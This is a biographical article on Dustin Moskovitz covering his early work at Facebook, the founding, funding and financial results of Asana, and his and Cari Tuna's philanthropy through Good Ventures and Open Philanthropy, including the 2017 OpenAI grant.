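# Dustin Moskovitz: Facebook, Asana and Good Ventures

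## Harvard and Facebook, 2002 to 2008

Dustin Moskovitz (born 22 May 1984) is an American software entrepreneur and philanthropist. He co-founded Facebook, the social network that Mark Zuckerberg put online at Harvard University in February 2004. His fortune began with a share of Facebook that he received at nineteen. In 2008 he co-founded Asana, a San Francisco company that sells software for assigning and tracking work, and he now chairs its board. He and Cari Tuna, now his wife, give through Good Ventures, a private foundation they set up in 2011. Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends most of Good Ventures' grants.

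### Suite H33

Moskovitz grew up in central Florida and entered Harvard in 2002. First-year students live in their own dormitories, then form groups that move together into a residential house for three years. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he recalled having few friends at Harvard and joining his girlfriend's group, which happened to include Zuckerberg. In LaunchRock's *Authentic Growth*, he described himself and Zuckerberg as "pseudo-randomly paired".

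David Kirkpatrick's *The Beginning* (2010) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is the opening chapter of *The Facebook Effect*, a history of the company that quotes Moskovitz and Zuckerberg at length. The two met in September 2003, on the day they moved into Suite H33 in Kirkland House, which had two small bedrooms and a common room where everyone kept a desk. Zuckerberg shared one bedroom with Chris Hughes, who studied history and literature, and Moskovitz shared the other with Billy Olson.

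According to the introductory biography in Ferriss's *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*, Moskovitz spent two years at Harvard as an economics major, though he told Stratechery that he took only two economics courses. He was not a programmer, but in high school he had built websites for pay with Dreamweaver, a visual page editor, learned how web hosting worked, and earned commissions from Amazon on products he reviewed.

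### Joining Thefacebook

Zuckerberg wrote the first version of the site alone, as he testified on 25 April 2006 in litigation between Facebook and ConnectU, a company whose founders accused him of taking their idea. According to the published transcript, *Zuckerberg Deposition* (2015), he said that he coded the site in one to two weeks in January 2004 and launched it on 4 February, and that Moskovitz was not yet working with him. Moskovitz joined around the middle of February. Kirkpatrick writes that Moskovitz signed an employment contract about a week after the launch.

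Moskovitz helped launch thefacebook.com at every college after Harvard, so the usual statement that he helped launch the site is a little loose. His own memory of the start is vaguer. He told Stratechery that "we" began in December or January, and that his first contribution was an email server to send new users a confirmation link, which he thought of as a favour and not as a job. Zuckerberg's 2006 testimony is probably more reliable on dates, since he gave it only two years after the events.

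Before the launch, Zuckerberg had agreed to keep two-thirds of the venture and give one-third to Eduardo Saverin, a classmate who put in money and handled the business side. When Moskovitz joined, the split changed to 65 percent for Zuckerberg, 30 percent for Saverin and 5 percent for Moskovitz.

Some accounts name four founders and some five, because nobody defined the term. Zuckerberg acknowledged this in the *Zuckerberg Deposition*, saying that he was the founder because he made the site, and that the cofounders were the people who joined very soon afterwards, namely Moskovitz, Hughes and Saverin. Kirkpatrick also counts a "founding quartet", complete once Hughes became the site's spokesman. The fifth name is Andrew McCollum, a classmate who designed the original logo and who belongs on the list if that kind of early contribution makes someone a founder. Moskovitz is a founder by all of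 these counts, and even by a narrower one that includes only the partners in the company Saverin registered in Florida in April 2004: Zuckerberg, Moskovitz and Saverin.

### One college after another

Zuckerberg liked to tell a story about how his roommate Moskovitz learned to program. When Moskovitz offered to help with the site, Zuckerberg objected that Moskovitz couldn't code. Moskovitz went home for the weekend with a copy of *PERL for Dummies* and came back ready to start, but the site was not written in Perl.

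Kirkpatrick reports weeks of work that fit the anecdote, although it sounds polished for the stage. Moskovitz copied Zuckerberg's code wherever he could and learned the rest from Zuckerberg and Adam D'Angelo, a school friend of Zuckerberg's who helped from his dormitory at the California Institute of Technology. Moskovitz was not always quick, and people in Kirkland House called him "the ox" for his persistence.

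His main task was adding colleges, each of which took about half a day. He first worked out how the college formed its email addresses, because users needed a college address to join and could join only that college's network. He then collected the lists of courses and dormitories and set up a link to the student newspaper, since profiles at that time showed any article that mentioned their owner. Finally, he built a separate database for the college. Zuckerberg had written the code for Harvard alone, so Moskovitz had to generalise it. He told Stratechery that the result was almost like running a different application for every campus.

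The site opened at Columbia on 25 February, at Stanford the next day and at Yale on the 29th. Zuckerberg chose those three because each already had its own social network, so they would test the site against the strongest competition he could find. Dartmouth and Cornell followed on 7 March, and MIT, Princeton, Brown, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania joined within weeks. A month after its launch, the site had about 10,000 active users, and by the end of March it had more than 30,000.

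Facebook had enough demand to expand faster, but "our growth to other colleges was always constrained by our server capacity," Moskovitz told Kirkpatrick. He and Zuckerberg delayed adding new colleges while they repaired the site for existing users. Students at one college, such as Harvard, also could not see profiles at another, such as Stanford, and many complained. Zuckerberg and Moskovitz decided to let two people at different colleges connect if both agreed, and Facebook kept that rule for friendships afterwards.

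Zuckerberg remained the senior engineer. He testified that he usually redesigned the underlying system because he had more experience, that he and Moskovitz both fixed bugs, and that he did not believe anyone else worked on the site before the end of May. Moskovitz stood out for his urgency. Zuckerberg told Kirkpatrick that he still saw the site as one project among several, whereas Moskovitz would drop the paper he was writing to launch first at any college where he heard a rival might open. Moskovitz once used the site's data for a statistics class to show that any student was within two degrees of everybody else on the same campus, and he got an A.

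### Palo Alto and the engineering posts

By June 2004 the site had 250,000 members at 34 schools, according to BookBrowse's *Facebook's Early Days*. Zuckerberg, Moskovitz and Hughes rented a small house in Palo Alto, California, for the summer, planning to return to Harvard in the autumn. Two Harvard students joined them as interns. Zuckerberg later estimated that the site expanded from about 30 colleges to more than 100 that summer.

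Zuckerberg and Moskovitz then stayed in California. Advertising revenue, the reason BookBrowse gives, seems at best part of the explanation, because that same summer Sean Parker, co-creator of the music-sharing program Napster, joined as president and helped persuade Peter Thiel to invest $500,000.

Moskovitz became Facebook's first chief technology officer and later its vice president of engineering. The biography in Asana's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists both titles within a term that began in February 2004, but does not give the date of the change. He has described one piece of the engineering in some detail. Web pages in those years reloaded completely at every click, which could take twenty seconds on the rival network Friendster. He helped redesign Facebook so that the browser downloaded a body of code once and then replaced as little of the page as possible.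 In a photo album, for instance, clicking the arrow changed only the picture.

Managing people suited him less. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz unveils new company, Asana* (2011) describes him as a vice president who spent more and more of his time trying to keep up with hundreds of new employees. He told Stratechery that he ran engineering until 2007 and then turned to building tools for his colleagues, including the one that led to Asana. An October 2008 news report, *Facebook co-founder leaves for new venture*, supports this, noting that Facebook's website by then described him as a member of the technical staff responsible for internal tools and strategy. Accounts that say he resigned as chief technology officer are therefore wrong about his job.

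### The departure

Facebook confirmed on Friday 3 October 2008 that Moskovitz was leaving to start a company with Justin Rosenstein, an engineer who had come from Google the year before. VentureBeat, which printed both men's farewell notes, reported that they planned to stay for at least another month and had not yet set up the new company. Moskovitz left in November, according to Asana.

In his letter to colleagues, he gave two reasons. The first was that while helping to build Facebook he had found "another passion: making companies themselves run better". He had tried to pursue it as a manager but kept returning to code: "I didn't want to construct efficiencies, I wanted to engineer them." The second was that he had concluded that building tools for every company in the world was a different project from building them for one, and needed an organisation designed solely for that purpose.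 Facebook could have attempted it only by pulling people off its own product, and he wrote that he would not have agreed to that. Rosenstein confirms in his note that they had considered doing the work inside Facebook and decided it would be good for neither the company nor them.

VentureBeat described Moskovitz's departure as part of a "steady exodus" and wondered whether Facebook was losing its pull. Hughes had already left daily work there to help run Barack Obama's online campaign. Moskovitz denied losing faith in the company and predicted that it would reach a billion members. Zuckerberg said he would always turn to Moskovitz for advice. In MediaPost's *Facebook Co-founder Moskovitz Exits Company*, a company spokesman said the move was not completely surprising given how entrepreneurial the founders were.

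Seventeen years later he gave Stratechery a more personal reason. At 22 or 23, he had been working in a corporate environment of about 800 people and "didn't particularly like it", and he did not want to be "the big manager". This is compatible with his farewell letter to those colleagues, which hinted that management had not worked for him but was not the place to say so more bluntly.

Moskovitz wrote in the letter that he and Zuckerberg knew from the beginning that the world needed Facebook, and that colleges were a stepping stone. He similarly told Kirkpatrick that going beyond colleges came up in the conversation in which he was hired. Zuckerberg remembered less certainty, which casts some doubt on the letter's claim. Harvard Magazine's *How Facebook Escaped Harvard* recounts that in 2012 he told young founders he had assumed another company, perhaps Microsoft, would build the version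 for the whole world.

### *The Social Network*

The 2010 film *The Social Network*, based on Ben Mezrich's book *The Accidental Billionaires*, portrays the site's early months. Moskovitz responded to the trailer that July on Quora, a question-and-answer site, before the film came out.

VentureBeat reported that Moskovitz thought the story dwelt on things that hadn't mattered, such as the Winklevoss twins, two of the students behind the ConnectU lawsuit, and left out the many people who had supported the founders at the time. He wrote that he had never met the twins and that they had no part in building the site. He also found the trailer much more exciting than the year he remembered, in which "mostly we just worked a lot and stressed out about things", and joked that he would choose to remember the drinking and sex instead.

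Moskovitz was milder about Zuckerberg than one might expect. In the rest of the reply, which AwardsDaily (2010) reproduced, he said that the book and script openly attacked his friend, but that the trailer still showed Zuckerberg's good qualities. Moskovitz was not a neutral observer, since he was a friend and a large shareholder. His point about the twins also holds only for the making of the site, because their claim later became an expensive problem for the company.

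### The shares

In the autumn of 2010, Forbes was already calling Moskovitz, who is eight days younger than Zuckerberg, the youngest billionaire. The Harvard Crimson's *Zuckerberg Not the Youngest Billionaire* (2010) reported that Forbes put his fortune at $1.4 billion, all from a 6 percent stake in Facebook. The better-known ranking came in March 2011, when he first appeared on the magazine's worldwide list, at 26, with $2.7 billion. Later accounts usually call him the "youngest self-made billionaire", which follows if he was the youngest of all.

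Many of them add that he held 2.34 percent of Facebook at the time, which is inconsistent with the ranking. Facebook was then valued at $50 billion, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook lands six on Forbes billionaires list*, so a 2.34 percent stake would have been worth about $1.2 billion, less than half of what Forbes credited him with. LittleSis' *Dustin Moskovitz*, a profile from around the same time, says he had reportedly sold about 1 percent of the company in the previous year and kept an estimated 5 percent. The remaining stake would have been worth $2.5 billion, and the proceeds of the sale could account for the rest of Forbes' figure.

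Moskovitz must have received more shares after February 2004, when he held 5 percent of Facebook. New investors normally reduce founders' percentage stakes, yet Forbes put his at 6 percent in 2010.

Some accounts mistakenly date Moskovitz's title of world's youngest billionaire to 2012, probably because the press used it again when Facebook went public that May. On the day of the offering, Silicon Republic's *Meet the world's youngest billionaire* valued his 126 million shares at $4.8 billion, most of which he had already promised to give away.

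## Building and running Asana, 2008 to 2025

Moskovitz and Rosenstein incorporated their company in December 2008 as Smiley Abstractions and renamed it Asana the following July. Asana's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020), the prospectus published before the company's shares began trading, explains why they started it. At Facebook they had seen people spend their days in status meetings and long email threads, trying to find out who was responsible for what. They called this "work about work".

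Asana estimated in its prospectus that "work about work", its term for the effort of coordinating work, takes up 60 percent of the time of "knowledge workers", people who work mainly with information. A McKinsey survey that the company cited gave 28 percent for email, 19 percent for gathering information and 14 percent for internal communication, a total of 61 percent. That total probably overstates waste, because answering a customer's email or looking up a fact is often the job itself.

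### The tool and the product

While still at Facebook, Moskovitz and Rosenstein built a task-tracking tool that their colleagues adopted widely. Moskovitz told Stratechery that Google, Apple and Amazon each already had such a system, and that Rosenstein had built Google's. Other companies could not buy these internal tools. A few commercial products existed, including Basecamp and an early version of Jira, but Moskovitz thought Asana was mostly competing with email and meetings.

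The basic unit in Asana is the task, a piece of work with an owner and a due date, and a project is a group of tasks. If a charity were producing an issue of its magazine, for instance, the project might look like this:

| Task | Owner | Due | Waits for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the lead article | Ana | 3 March | |
| Choose the photographs | Ben | 5 March | |
| Lay out the pages | Carla | 12 March | Article and photographs |
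| Send the issue to the printer | Ben | 16 March | Layout |

If Ana moves her date to 10 March, Carla and the editor can see without a meeting that Carla's work will start late. Ben sees his two tasks in a personal list, alongside his tasks from other projects. A task can also belong to several projects without anyone keeping duplicates. Asana calls the underlying data model the "work graph" because it records the links between tasks, people and projects.

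The magazine example is loosely based on a real customer, the charity Whale and Dolphin Conservation, which found that its magazine took 25 percent less time to produce after it adopted Asana. Asana picked that case for its prospectus, so it is weak evidence about the typical customer.

Moskovitz also cared a great deal about speed. The design goal was for Asana to be faster than Notepad, the plain text editor many people used for to-do lists. He drew on the technique that had let Facebook change one photo without reloading the page. Users could press Enter to start a new task even without an internet connection.

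The founders showed the product publicly in 2011 and launched it commercially in April 2012, more than three years after incorporating. Moskovitz admits that they had not thought much about how to sell it. They had in mind Dropbox and Gmail, consumer products that people brought to work. They turned towards larger organisations later, as competitors multiplied. Most paying customers still began on their own, with a free version or a trial. In July 2020 Asana had more than 82,000 paying customers, but only 4.7 percent of its registered users were paying.

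### Who ran the company

According to Asana's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Rosenstein was chief executive from February 2009 to October 2010, though short biographies often say Moskovitz held the job from the start. Moskovitz then replaced him and remained chief executive until July 2025, while Rosenstein was president until February 2019. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he had done the job for 13 years, but it was almost 15. He said only that he and Rosenstein had switched roles in 2010 "by necessity".

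He also held several other posts during this time. He was chief financial officer from February 2009 to January 2017 and company secretary until October 2017, although he says he wanted to be an engineer. He became president in February 2019 and chair of the board in December 2019, and held all three top positions for more than five years. Two former Facebook colleagues also joined the board: D'Angelo, who had helped him learn to program, in December 2008, and Matthew Cohler, by then a venture capitalist, in November 2009.

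### Paying for Asana

Asana raised money from outside investors in the usual way, including $50 million in March 2016, as Clancy reported in *Former Facebook Execs Raise $50 Million More for Latest Venture* (2016). Over the next few years, however, Moskovitz himself became its most important source of money. These are his main purchases in Asana's filings:

| Date | What he bought | Price per share | Total |
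| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | New preferred shares | $5.23 | $37.1 million |
| June 2018 | Existing shares from other holders | $4.70 | $7.1 million |
| November 2018 | New preferred shares | $8.19 | $7.0 million |
| January 2020 | Convertible note | $31.58 (initial conversion price) | $300 million |
| June 2020 | Convertible note | $31.09 (initial conversion price) | $150 million |
| September 2022 | New Class A shares | $18.16 | $350 million |

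The June 2018 money went to the sellers, not to Asana. The January 2018 figure is uncertain because Asana reported selling 11.4 million shares in that round, but the purchases it listed add up to 13.9 million. The most likely explanation is that Moskovitz's $37.1 million includes a $15 million loan from 2017 that converted into shares at the same time. If so, he put in only about $22 million of new money.

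The two notes of 2020 were far larger. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. These notes had to convert unless Asana went bankrupt or something similar happened, in which case it would repay them in cash. Interest would accumulate at 3.5 percent a year, so the original $450 million would grow to $534.5 million by 2025. Asana would then give Moskovitz's trust between 17.0 and 27.2 million shares, depending on the share price. The company could convert the notes sooner, into the smallest number of shares, if its share price stayed above the conversion price for long enough. Moskovitz could not force an early conversion.

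Through the notes, Moskovitz would receive Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. He already had 39 percent of the votes in July 2020, and the new shares would increase both his voting control and his stake in the company.

Asana needed the money because it had decided to go public without raising capital. In an ordinary public offering, a company sells new shares through banks. Asana chose a direct listing, in which existing shareholders start selling their shares on the exchange and that morning's buy and sell orders set the opening price. Fortune (2020) noted that shareholders in such a listing usually face no lockup, a period after the listing when they may not sell. It also reported that Asana had lost $36 million in the three months to April 2020, on revenue of $48 million. The notes therefore supplied the cash that a public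 offering would normally raise. At the end of July, Asana held about $456 million in cash and securities, hardly more than the notes had brought in since January.

Private buyers had paid between $13.04 and $28 a share earlier in the year. Renaissance Capital (2020), a research firm that follows new listings, calculated that a price of $28 would value Asana at $5.3 billion. The shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 September 2020, at a valuation of about $5.5 billion. According to Asana's *SEC Form 4* (2020), a disclosure of trades by insiders, Moskovitz sold 900,000 shares that day at $27 to $29, for about $24.6 million. The sale was small compared with the $450 million he had just put into the company, and a direct listing needs existing shareholders to sell.

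Moskovitz later told Stratechery that Asana should have paused when the pandemic began, but that following through had felt necessary at the time.

In February 2019 Moskovitz also personally guaranteed the rent on Asana's new San Francisco headquarters for the initial term of just over 12 years, a risk not shown in the table. If Asana stopped paying, the landlord could demand the rent from him. Asana expected to spend about $457 million on rent and building work under the lease.

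Asana's *Form 8-K* (2022) records that Moskovitz invested in the company again on 7 September 2022, buying 19,273,127 new shares at $18.16 each, about $350 million in total. The share price was a little over half the initial conversion price of the 2020 notes. A committee of independent directors recommended the sale, and he accepted a limit on how he could vote the new shares.

The company announced the purchase with its quarterly results. Revenue rose 51 percent from a year earlier to $134.9 million, but the net loss grew from $68.4 million to $113 million. The shares rose in after-hours trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Asana’s stock pops on solid earnings beat and CEO’s $350M cash injection* (2022). The purchase probably explains only part of the rise, since the results also beat analysts' expectations.

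Moskovitz put $800 million into Asana in less than three years. Most founders of a company losing this much would have had to cut spending or sell a large stake to outsiders, and he could avoid both. But a company with such a backer is under less pressure to become profitable, and Asana had never made an annual profit by the time he stepped down.

### The results

Asana's fiscal years end on 31 January, so fiscal 2022 ended in January 2022. The last two columns compare $100 invested in Asana with $100 invested in the S&P index of information technology companies, both at the end of fiscal 2021, four months after Asana's listing. They show what each investment was worth at the end of each later fiscal year.

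| Fiscal year | Revenue | Net loss | $100 in Asana | $100 in the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $378 million | $288 million | $148 | $126 |
| 2023 | $547 million | $408 million | $44 | $107 |
| 2024 | $653 million | $257 million | $49 | $160 |
| 2025 | $724 million | $256 million | $60 | $204 |
| 2026 | $791 million | $189 million | $29 | $256 |

Moskovitz's successor ran Asana for slightly more than half of fiscal 2026. At the end of fiscal 2025, Moskovitz's last full year in charge, the $100 invested in Asana was worth $60, compared with $204 in the index.

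Revenue more than doubled over the period, but growth slowed every year, from 45 percent in fiscal 2023 to 9 percent in fiscal 2026. It had been 86 percent in fiscal 2020. Much of the slowdown came from existing customers. Software companies track this with a net retention rate, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. In July 2020 the rate was over 125 percent for customers spending at least $5,000 a year, so their spending had grown by more than a quarter. By January 2026 it was 97 percent, according to Asana's *Form 10-K* (2026), so these customers were spending slightly less than a year earlier. Their number had grown from about 8,000 to almost 26,000.

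The losses add up to about $1.4 billion over the five years. This total differs from cash spent because a company that pays staff partly in shares counts those shares as a cost. In fiscal 2020, for example, Asana's net loss was $119 million, but its operations used $40 million in cash.

The comparison with the index is somewhat harsh because the index includes chip makers and other companies that gained enormously from the AI boom. Subscription software companies generally fell from their 2021 peak, as Moskovitz pointed out to Stratechery, so an index of those companies would be a fairer comparison. Even so, a shareholder who bought Asana shares in early 2021 and held them lost most of their investment.

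Moskovitz's reported pay was $1 in each of these years, with no share awards. Asana reported $39.5 million in pay for his successor in fiscal 2026, nearly all of it the estimated value of share awards. Moskovitz already owned so many shares that he hardly needed awards to give him a stake in the share price.

### His view of the job

Three months after stepping down, Moskovitz said he had found being chief executive "quite exhausting". He told Stratechery that he is an introvert who does not like managing teams, and that he had to "put on this face day after day". He said he had intended to be head of engineering or to work more independently. He had expected the chief executive's job to get easier as the company matured. Instead, the first Trump presidency, the pandemic and conflicts over race left him reacting to problems when he would rather have been building the company. He called the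 last three years of running a public company "a nightmare".

He had hinted at the same dislike of management in his 2008 farewell letter to Facebook, which suggests that his later account was not just a harsher view formed after leaving the job. Royle, in *Facebook’s cofounder never wanted to be the boss*, compared him with the 82 percent of bosses whom researchers have called "accidental" managers. The comparison is loose because those managers are typically promoted for their technical skill and get no training, whereas Moskovitz co-founded Asana and could have hired someone else to run it much earlier.

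Several of the practices Moskovitz is known for would suit a person who finds management tiring. *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* lists No Meeting Wednesdays, coaching and "energy management" among the subjects of his conversation with Ferriss. Asana also told investors that it valued transparency and "distributed responsibility", which in principle leaves fewer decisions for the chief executive.

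Some evidence suggests that employees liked working at Asana. In its 2020 prospectus, the company reported that it kept more than 90 percent of its engineers each year, that a staff survey by the firm Culture Amp placed it in the top quarter of its peers for engagement, and that Fortune had named it one of the ten best small and medium workplaces three years running. But Asana selected these figures for investors, and they date from before the share price collapsed, when many employees held shares that were gaining value. Lorrie Norrington, the lead independent director, called Moskovitz a visionary leader and a mentor to many, but this is even weaker evidence because it comes from the press release announcing his departure.

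### The succession

On 10 March 2025, Asana (2025) announced that Moskovitz would step down once the board had found a successor, but would stay on as chair and keep his shares. He wanted to concentrate on product and AI strategy and give more of his energy to philanthropy.

Asana's shares fell 24 percent the next day. The company had announced Moskovitz's departure at the same time as its quarterly results and its forecast for the new year. Both the departure and the financial news probably contributed to the fall, and there is no good way to separate their effects. The Information, a technology news site, mentioned a "middling quarter" first when it reported the fall, while the interviewer at Stratechery took the fall as a sign that investors thought well of Moskovitz. Investors had reason to worry about the business in any case, since annual growth had just dropped from 19 percent to 11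 percent.

On the day of the fall, Martin Peers of The Information published a column headed "Moskovitz Should Sell Asana". The results in the table make a reasonable case for a sale. Growth was slowing, the company had never made an annual profit, and its chief executive wanted to spend his time on something else. A larger software company could have sold Asana's product to its own customers and cut duplicated costs. But Moskovitz believed Asana was well positioned for long-term growth, and a sale was unlikely without his agreement because he was, according to Norrington, the majority shareholder. The share price so far supports Peers's view. It more than halved over fiscal 2026, although part of that drop came before his column.

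Asana named Dan Rogers chief executive on 25 June 2025 (Asana, 2025), and he took over on 21 July. Rogers had run LaunchDarkly, which makes tools for software developers, since 2023. Before that he was president of the data security company Rubrik and head of marketing at ServiceNow, a workplace software company much larger than Asana.

Moskovitz told Stratechery that he wanted Rogers partly for his work on pricing. Asana charges for its main product by the number of users, so it could lose revenue if AI let customers employ fewer people. Rogers had been moving LaunchDarkly towards charging by usage instead. Asana had begun to do the same with AI Studio, which lets customers hand steps in a process to an AI model. Moskovitz hoped the price per user would fall over time, perhaps to zero.

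## The Giving Pledge, Good Ventures and its grants, 2010 to 2025

Moskovitz promised in December 2010 to give away most of his Facebook fortune, more than a year before Asana began selling its product. He made the promise through the Giving Pledge, a campaign Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates had started that June. The Giving Pledge (2010) announced on 8 December that 17 more families had joined, including Moskovitz and Zuckerberg, bringing the total to 57.

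The pledge asks very rich people to give more than half of their wealth to charity. Fortune's *Charity on a grand scale* (2011) explains that they can do this during their lives or at death. Signatories choose their own causes, and nobody can make them pay, because the pledge is what the campaign calls "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract". Billionaires in general give slowly. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that three-quarters of the wealthiest Americans had given away less than 5 percent of their wealth.

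It is slightly unclear whether Tuna signed with him. The 2010 announcement lists Moskovitz alone, although it names several other couples together. They were not yet married, and Fortune noted that his letter called her his "partner" in philanthropy. The campaign's website now gives both names with the year 2010, and Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna* calls her the youngest signatory in the pledge's history, at 25. She was evidently part of the commitment from the start, even if the campaign publicly counted only him.

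In the Giving Pledge letter *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (2010), Moskovitz wrote that Facebook had earned him money "beyond my wildest expectations". He saw it "not as personal wealth, but as a tool" for doing more good. He named no causes but said he and Tuna would look for them over the next few years.

### Effective altruism

They took their approach to giving from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. According to *Cari Tuna*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tuna discovered the idea in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer. The book also led her to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the organisations that achieve the most with each extra dollar. She and Moskovitz soon met Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell.

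Most people had advised Moskovitz and Tuna to give to whatever they felt passionate about. The couple recall in *Our Story* that this advice did not help them much, because they cared most about having the biggest impact they could. Karnofsky told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that adding iodine to salt easily prevents. Americans rarely think about it because their salt already contains iodine. The couple wondered how many other problems like this existed.

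Moskovitz has also signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise 10 percent of their income to effective charities. This pledge makes more sense for people who live on a salary, since his salary at Asana was $1 and he has already promised more than half of his wealth through the Giving Pledge.

### Good Ventures

Tuna left her job as a reporter at the Wall Street Journal in 2011 to work full-time on Good Ventures, while Moskovitz ran Asana. She studied the history of philanthropy and interviewed hundreds of people. Moskovitz supplied most of the money, from his shares in Facebook and later Asana. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists Tuna as chair of the foundation's board, Moskovitz as its secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, as the third member.

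"Good Ventures" refers to more than one organisation. The couple began with a public charity in 2011. In 2012 they created the private foundation and a for-profit investment firm that donates its net earnings to the foundation, according to Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership*. The foundation's tax filings do not cover everything the couple gives, which matters when comparing totals.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna aim to go further than the Giving Pledge. In 2012 they wanted to give away the majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. They now say the "vast majority", and have promised to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door".

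The foundation's assets were still growing at the end of 2024. Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, lists $5.9 billion for 2023 and $7.9 billion for 2024. In 2024 the foundation took in $1.51 billion and spent $377 million. At a 5 percent return, $7.9 billion would earn almost $400 million a year, so the foundation would have to spend considerably more than it did in 2024 to use up its money. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching that level of spending.

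Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, may already have met the terms of the Giving Pledge, if money in their own foundation counts. They had given away about $5 billion by 2025 and had another $7.9 billion in the foundation. Forbes put Moskovitz's remaining fortune at $10.2 billion in April 2026. These figures come from different dates, but they suggest that somewhat more than half of the money had been given away or put in the foundation.

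### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and Good Ventures made large grants to GiveWell's top-rated charities that December. On 28 June 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky 2012) announced a close partnership in which the two organisations planned to "act as a single team".

GiveWell had meanwhile started GiveWell Labs, a project to study causes where results are harder to measure than for, say, malaria nets. It renamed the project the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

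Open Philanthropy was now independent of GiveWell but had little independence from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz at one time chaired the five-member board of its research nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy listed Tuna and Makan among the other members. These three made up the whole board of Good Ventures and a majority of Open Philanthropy's. Tuna now chairs the organisation, and Moskovitz is a board member.

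Tuna says she and Moskovitz kept Open Philanthropy separate from Good Ventures, rather than hiring staff there, because they wanted research that other donors could use too. For about a decade, Open Philanthropy mostly worked on finding enough good grants for the couple to fund. It then began to raise money from others, including more than $125 million from twelve philanthropic partners for a fund against lead poisoning.

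Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to mark this change. It directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reported that November that Moskovitz and Tuna had given more than $600 million in 2025. Other donors therefore supplied roughly a quarter of the combined amount, and the couple still funded most of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking.

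### Where the money goes

Good Ventures' *Our Giving* puts the total since 2011 at $5 billion. Coefficient Giving's own figure, "over $4 billion", starts in 2014.

Good Ventures publishes examples for each cause but does not break down the $5 billion by cause. Global health was still the largest category in late 2025, although spending on AI safety had risen, according to a summary of a Forbes article in Good Ventures' *In the News*. The best partial breakdown is for 2023, when Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Of this, $155 million (27 percent) went to charities and projects that GiveWell had identified. Global health received more than that in total, because Open Philanthropy also found other grants in the field itself. Good Ventures chose only about $4 million of grants that year without Open Philanthropy.

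The table gives examples from the four best-known causes.

| Cause | Grantee | Work or reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global health | Charities recommended by GiveWell | More than 100,000 lives saved, by GiveWell's estimate |
| Farm animal welfare | Open Wing Alliance | More than 2,500 company commitments to use only cage-free eggs |
| Pandemic preparedness | SecureBio | Searches wastewater for new pathogens |
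| AI safety | BlueDot Impact | More than 4,500 people trained |

The estimate of lives saved is better evidence of impact than the number of people who took an AI course. The estimate draws on research into treatments such as malaria medicine, while the course figure is little evidence of whether AI became safer. Coefficient Giving accepts this difference. It tries to compare global health grants in common terms, but relies more on its staff's judgement when a grant aims to make a rare catastrophe less likely.

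It chooses causes by three criteria: how many people or animals a problem affects and how badly, how little others already spend on it, and how much good more money would do. Lead poisoning did well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, yet before the new fund, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year fighting it. In Bangladesh, where sellers had added lead to turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 percent after the food safety authority acted.

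Tuna told Stanford PACS that her team had identified lead exposure as a possible cause to fund in 2019, but then waited too long to act, partly for more research.

### The OpenAI grant

Good Ventures has no employees, so staff at Coefficient Giving do most of the work on its grants. They investigate an organisation, recommend an amount, arrange the payment from the couple's money and later check what the grant achieved. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was unusually large, but Open Philanthropy (2017) explained it in enough detail for readers to follow these steps.

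OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory, less than two years old. It approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders, other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and their own technical advisers. They recommended $30 million in general support, or $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a fuller one before any renewal.

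The grant's main purpose was to gain influence at OpenAI. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership, though it thought the money would probably be useful by itself.

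It also explained why it was giving OpenAI much more than it had given other groups working on AI risk. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", and a seat on its board might be worth far more than any single research project. The prediction about OpenAI's importance has held up very well.

Open Philanthropy disclosed a serious conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advice was therefore not independent, though the disclosure let readers discount the recommendation.

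Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, and Good Ventures describes it as one that "the Open Philanthropy Project awarded". Neither organisation specifies which legal entity paid. The money was almost certainly Moskovitz and Tuna's, since Open Philanthropy worked mainly for them at the time. Moskovitz did not make the gift in his own name, so accounts that call him the donor are simplified.

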